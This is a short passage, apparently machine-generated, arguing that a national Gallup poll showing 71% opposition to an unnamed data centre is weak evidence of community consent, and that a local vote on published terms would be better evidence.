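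Polls bear most directly on the argument from consent, because pollsters can ask whether a community wants something. But the 71% who expressed opposition in Gallup's poll were asked about an unnamed data centre, with no details of its price, its water plan or what it would offer the town. Some of them might accept a particular project on good terms, and some supporters might change their minds after reading the contract. A local vote on published terms would be better evidence of consent than a national poll.
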